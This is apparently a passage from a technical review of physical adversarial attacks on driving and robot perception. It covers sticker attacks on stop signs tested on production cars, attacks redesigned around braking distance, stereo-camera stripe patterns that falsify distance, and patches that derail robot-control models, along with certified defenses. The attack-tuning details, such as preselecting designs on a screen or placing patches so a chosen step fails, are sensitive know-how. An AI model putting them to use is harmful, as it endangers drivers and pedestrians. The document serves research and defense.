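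The team chose three published sticker attacks, RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE, that had already carried over from one detector to another in physical tests. None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt the attacks. In the original papers' setups, the rebuilt versions had success rates of 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent, compared with the published 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on cars. The team computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, because the cars' software is secret. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairs make 30 combinations.

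They ran each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph from about 50 meters away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit when passing the sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The table shows the number of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Transfer rate in original paper | Stop sign, C1 | Stop sign, C2 | Speed limit, C2 to C4 |
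|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Two combinations, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, succeeded all three times, and the other 28 never succeeded. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks transferred between models. FTE had the best published rate and had once fooled an unnamed production car, but here it failed in all 30 runs.

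Three runs are too few to judge any one combination reliably. An attack that works 60 percent of the time still fails three times in a row in about one case in 16, so some of the 28 may be unreliable rather than harmless. The team also estimates that its results apply to a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands, although the team tested one model each from four of them.

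### Signs that a car remembers

One reason for the low success rate may be that many cars keep detected signs in memory. The team showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it only after passing its position. C1 never kept it. An ordinary tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

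Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n moments, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. The chances of fooling the car are therefore

hiding: pⁿ  and  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, the hiding attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time and the appearing attack 99.9 percent. To have a 50 percent chance of success over ten moments, a hiding attack needs a p of about 0.93 and an appearing attack about 0.07.

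Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart show the same sticker in the same light from almost the same angle. An attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 50 percent of the time. The true rates probably lie between these extremes. Success also depends on distance, so p changes during the approach.

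Test speed matters for cars with memory. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The cars with memory therefore had about six times as long to detect each sign as they would on an ordinary road, where the same stickers might be more effective.

To estimate the effect at road speeds, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches and measure the share fᵢ of frames in which the attack succeeds in each one. If the detector can see the sign from a distance d, the car drives at speed v, and memorizing a sign takes a time t, the car has d/(vt) chances to memorize it. Spreading these evenly over the stretches gives a hiding rate of

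f₁^(d/(nvt)) · f₂^(d/(nvt)) · … · fₙ^(d/(nvt))

The table gives their white-box results, averaged over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorizing times from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average over all distances | Weakest 5-meter stretch | Allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The last column is calculated, not measured in a road test, and it still treats the chances as independent. It may also understate the danger of the attacks. RP2 and SIB are weakest between 5 and 10 meters from the sign. A car traveling at 30 mph needs about 15 meters to stop, so if it first detects the sign within that range, it will run past the sign, but the attack still counts as a failure.

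Memory reverses the ranking of hiding and appearing attacks by success rate. On single frames, SIB's white-box hiding attack was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. With memory, the calculated success rates are 45.1 percent for hiding and 87.6 percent for appearing. Against models the attacks were not computed on, those rates are 12.4 and 64.2 percent. The tests on cars covered only hiding, so they don't show how the cars would respond to appearing attacks, which memory makes more successful.

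Memory for signs can't fully explain the results on cars. No attack fooled C1, which lacks this memory, and both successful combinations were against C2, which has it. C1's detector may differ too much from the surrogates for the attacks to transfer.

### Selecting signs before a road test

An earlier test had more success because the researchers chose their signs carefully. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered whole speed limit signs instead of adding stickers. They used only shades of grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. They computed the changes using two small classifiers they had trained on German signs.

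Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the team first showed about 1,500 designs on a television. They photographed the screen from different angles at distances of 7 to 15 meters, then ran the pictures through a classifier that had not been used to make the designs. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90 percent of the views where it classified the original sign correctly. The team selected a smaller set of these by hand and printed them.

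On a test track in Israel, the researchers drove a production car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign recognition system. About 40 percent of the signs fooled the system, and those did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car reported the false speed limit or if the system froze for about a minute. If the car did not react, they counted the sign as a failure, although the same result would be a success in a test of hiding attacks.

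The 40 percent figure is a share of preselected signs on one car, so it isn't comparable with the 6.67 percent above. But an attacker can also preselect signs and needs only one that works.

### Simulations that include braking

Neither of these road tests measured whether a car would drive differently, because the systems only displayed or reported signs. Closed-loop simulations measure this by letting the detector's output affect the simulated car's steering and braking, which determine what its camera records next.

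For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed stop signs with published attacks meant to hide them from detectors, and filmed the signs from distances of 45 to 4 meters. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range, then dropped the same share of detections at random in a driving simulator. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from the driving system Baidu Apollo, and a speed controller of the kind used in the driver assistance program OpenPilot.

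The strongest attack hid the sign from the detector in 71.2 percent of frames, but no attack made the car run a stop sign in any test at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the detector often misses it even without an attack, and failed at distances where the car had room to brake. With the SIB attack, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 meters away, just before the point where a car at 30 mph has to brake.

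The team then redesigned the attacks for braking. As a car approaches a sign at constant speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The original attacks weighted every size equally during optimization. The redesigned attacks weight a sign s pixels wide by 1/s² and use only the sizes that occur between the farthest distance at which the detector works and the shortest distance in which the car can stop. The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign in ten runs with the redesigned attacks. The original attacks never succeeded in these conditions.

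| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | not counted | not counted |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | not counted |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The team left out speeds at which the car ran the sign even when it was unaltered. The 10 percent figure required an extra penalty on fine detail.

The original attacks' zero rate also depended on the settings. With gentler braking over a longer distance, the original FTE attack made the car run the sign in up to half of the trials at 35 mph. Dropping frames at random may also have favored the car, because real misses occur in consecutive frames, and a long series of misses makes a tracker discard a sign. For pedestrians, the original T-shirt pattern by Xu's team already caused collisions in about 47 percent of simulated trials, and the redesigned version caused them in about 82 percent.

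Appearing attacks can also fail in a full driving system. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put it on pedestrians' shirts in the CARLA driving simulator. A single pedestrian never made the car stop for a supposed stop sign in ten runs, although the driving model detected extra stop signs. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the picture, stopped it in five of ten runs when they walked along with the car, and in none when they stood still. The pattern apparently had to stay in the driving model's view for some time, whereas the production cars could store a sign within a second.

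It is unclear how much the hidden pattern contributed. Two walking pedestrians with the unaltered flower on their shirts stopped the car in three of ten runs, and a difference of two runs could easily be due to chance. Pedestrians in plain shirts stopped it once.

Newer driving systems often plan a path directly from camera images, without first listing signs and vehicles. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a single printable patch design against such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of planned paths that came dangerously close in time to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. On one representative drive, no planned path left the road or went the wrong way.

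### Stripes that change the measured distance

A car can also brake for no reason when it recognizes every object correctly but gets a distance wrong. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each point shifts between them:

distance = focal length × spacing of the cameras / shift

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 12 centimeters apart, a point 10 meters away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the point is part of a striped pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, it looks the same as the points one stripe to either side. Matching it with one of those points changes the measured shift to 12.4 or 4.4 pixels and the estimated distance to 6.8 or 19 meters.

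Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns because of how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With the commercial ZED2 camera, they could make obstacles seem up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. Deep learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness. In a real driving setting, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and simulations showed the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h.

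*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same matching error without an attacker. The researchers also developed defenses that recognize repeating patterns and avoid choosing the wrong match.

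None of this requires an optimized pattern or a wrong label. A patch certificate for a classifier would still be valid, since the label would still be "car", but it would guarantee nothing about the distance to the car.

### Patches against robot-control models

Patches also disrupt models that control robots from camera images. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimized a 25-centimeter square patch on one such model, FastWAM, and placed it under the object the robot had to handle. They then used the patch unchanged on four other models. The table shows the share of 400 simulated runs in which the robot completed its task.

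| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The attack transferred far better than the stickers did to cars. This may be partly because all five models performed the same benchmark tasks, while the cars' software and training data have no known connection to the surrogates. For FastWAM, about half of the drop comes from having any patch under the object, since a patch of random colors already causes many failures.

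Placement mattered as much as the pattern. When the same patch lay elsewhere on the table, the models completed between 50 and 91 percent of tasks. When Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object in two-object tasks, the robot finished only 7 of 300 runs, but it handled the first object correctly in about 90 percent of the failures. An attacker can therefore choose which step fails by moving the patch. Printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

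The attacker may not need to watch the whole task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed patch from only the beginning of a run, and it still lowered success rates in simulation and on real robots. Physical robots have some protection that simulated ones lack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* notes that movement smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly make up for bad commands.

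### How reassuring the failed attacks are

Based on the results on production cars, someone who prints a published sticker is unlikely to fool a given car. An attack has to carry over to unknown software, hide the sign for most of the approach, and work at distances where the car can still brake. Published attacks rarely meet all three conditions, and frame-by-frame success rates don't show this.

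But the 6.67 percent is an average over fixed attacks, and an attacker can adapt. Someone who wants to fool C2 needs only one of the two combinations that worked every time. Anyone who buys or rents the car can test many designs by watching the display, much as Morgulis's team filtered its signs on a television. The redesigned attacks in the 2023 simulations show how much an attacker gains from knowing the braking distance.

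Memory wouldn't necessarily stop such an attacker. In the physical tests, the redesigned FTE attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 93.4 percent of frames taken from 20 to 25 meters away, and in at least 99.7 percent of those taken from farther away. At 35 mph, a camera taking 20 pictures a second gets about six in each 5-meter stretch. If the frames were independent, the attack would have about a 65 percent chance of hiding the sign in every frame until the car was too close to stop. Low transfer rates are therefore evidence of how common successful attacks may be, but they don't set an upper limit on what an informed attacker can do.

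### What a proof about the whole loop needs

A proof could set such a limit, but it would have to cover the car's behavior as well as the label. The car's state (its position and speed) determines what the camera sees, apart from the attacker's changes. The perception software turns the picture into an estimate, the controller turns the estimate into a command, and the command leads to the next state. A common kind of safety proof identifies a set of safe states and shows that, from every state in the set and for every picture the attacker could cause there, the command keeps the car inside the set.

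Certified accuracy is a share of test pictures, so it can't prove that a vehicle will act safely. A safety proof requires a guarantee for every state the car can reach, including those with a distant sign or low sun. It also requires the perception system's estimate to be correct, not merely unchanged by the attack. If the defense can raise an alarm, the proof must include a safe response, such as slowing down early enough.

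The guarantee must also be in units the controller can use. Suppose a car has to stop before an obstacle, and its distance estimate is wrong by at most e. At speed v with deceleration a, it stays safe if it brakes as soon as

estimated distance ≤ v²/(2a) + e

At 40 km/h and a braking deceleration of 6 meters per second squared, the first term is about 10 meters. If an attacker can add 20 meters to the estimated distance, the car would have to brake whenever an obstacle appeared to be within 30 meters. That is safe in principle, but the car would stop constantly in traffic.

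If a vehicle remembers the signs it has detected, a safety proof against hiding attacks needs less. Wang and colleagues point out that a defense has to reveal a hidden sign only once, but must succeed every time against appearing attacks. Suppose each frame independently had a 10 percent chance of being certified, which is roughly ObjectSeeker's rate for objects with a patch on them in driving scenes. At least one of ten frames would then be certified in 65 percent of approaches. In practice, though, signs that fail in one frame tend to fail in the next. A safety proof would need at least one certified frame before the vehicle reaches braking distance on every approach.

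*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites two approaches from the control side: perception contracts, which state how large the perception error may be for the controller to remain safe, and controllers designed to tolerate a known measurement error. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, argue that Lp limits on pixels fail to capture the simple structure of many real changes. They bound how the image changes with the system's state and use this to compute a region that contains every state the system can reach. They tested the method on benchmark control problems, which are much simpler than traffic. *VISION-SLS* (2026) explains that methods with guarantees mostly handle systems with few variables or treat estimation and control separately, while learned controllers can handle complex images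 but are hard to certify.

### A certificate for a robot's whole run

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a patch certificate with closed-loop robot control. It adapts PatchCleanser's double masking to models that return movements instead of labels. A model rarely returns exactly the same movement for two masked views, so the defense requires the movements to agree only within a tolerance.

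At each decision, the defense masks the camera pictures in one place and computes a movement. It then adds each possible second mask in turn and checks that the new movement is within a set tolerance of the first. If all of them are, the robot carries out the first movement. Suppose the first movement is 4.0 centimeters to the left, the movements computed with a second mask range from 3.8 to 4.3 centimeters, and the tolerance is 0.5 centimeters. One of the second masks hides the whole patch, so at least one of these movements is free of the attacker's influence. The robot's movement is within 0.5 centimeters of that one, whichever it is.

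The tolerance differs for each pair of masks, because hiding the robot's gripper changes the movement more than hiding an empty corner. The team measures these differences on clean runs and scales all the tolerances by one factor. They choose the factor so that a new clean run has at least a 50 percent chance of passing the check at every decision. A larger factor would let more runs pass but would weaken the guarantee on each movement.

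A run is certified if every decision in it passes. The patch may move between decisions, as long as it fits inside the assumed square in each camera's image. In simulation with patches, four defended models completed 83.5 to 94 percent of their tasks on average, and 61.75 to 94 percent of runs were both successful and certified. On a real robot, a model completed nine of ten runs without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defense. Three of those six were certified.

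These certified shares count runs under particular attacks. A different patch could make more decisions fail the check, so the shares are not lower bounds, as certified accuracy is. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever a run passes, each movement was close to one computed without the patch.

Keeping each movement within the tolerance doesn't guarantee that the robot succeeds, because the movement used for comparison comes from a picture with two pieces missing and may be wrong, and small deviations can add up over many steps. The team therefore proves success only by assuming that every run whose movements all stay within the tolerance completes the task. They support this assumption with experiments on masked pictures but do not prove it. For a car, the corresponding assumption would be that every sequence of steering and braking commands within the tolerance avoids a collision. Proving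 that would require a model of the car, the road and the other traffic.
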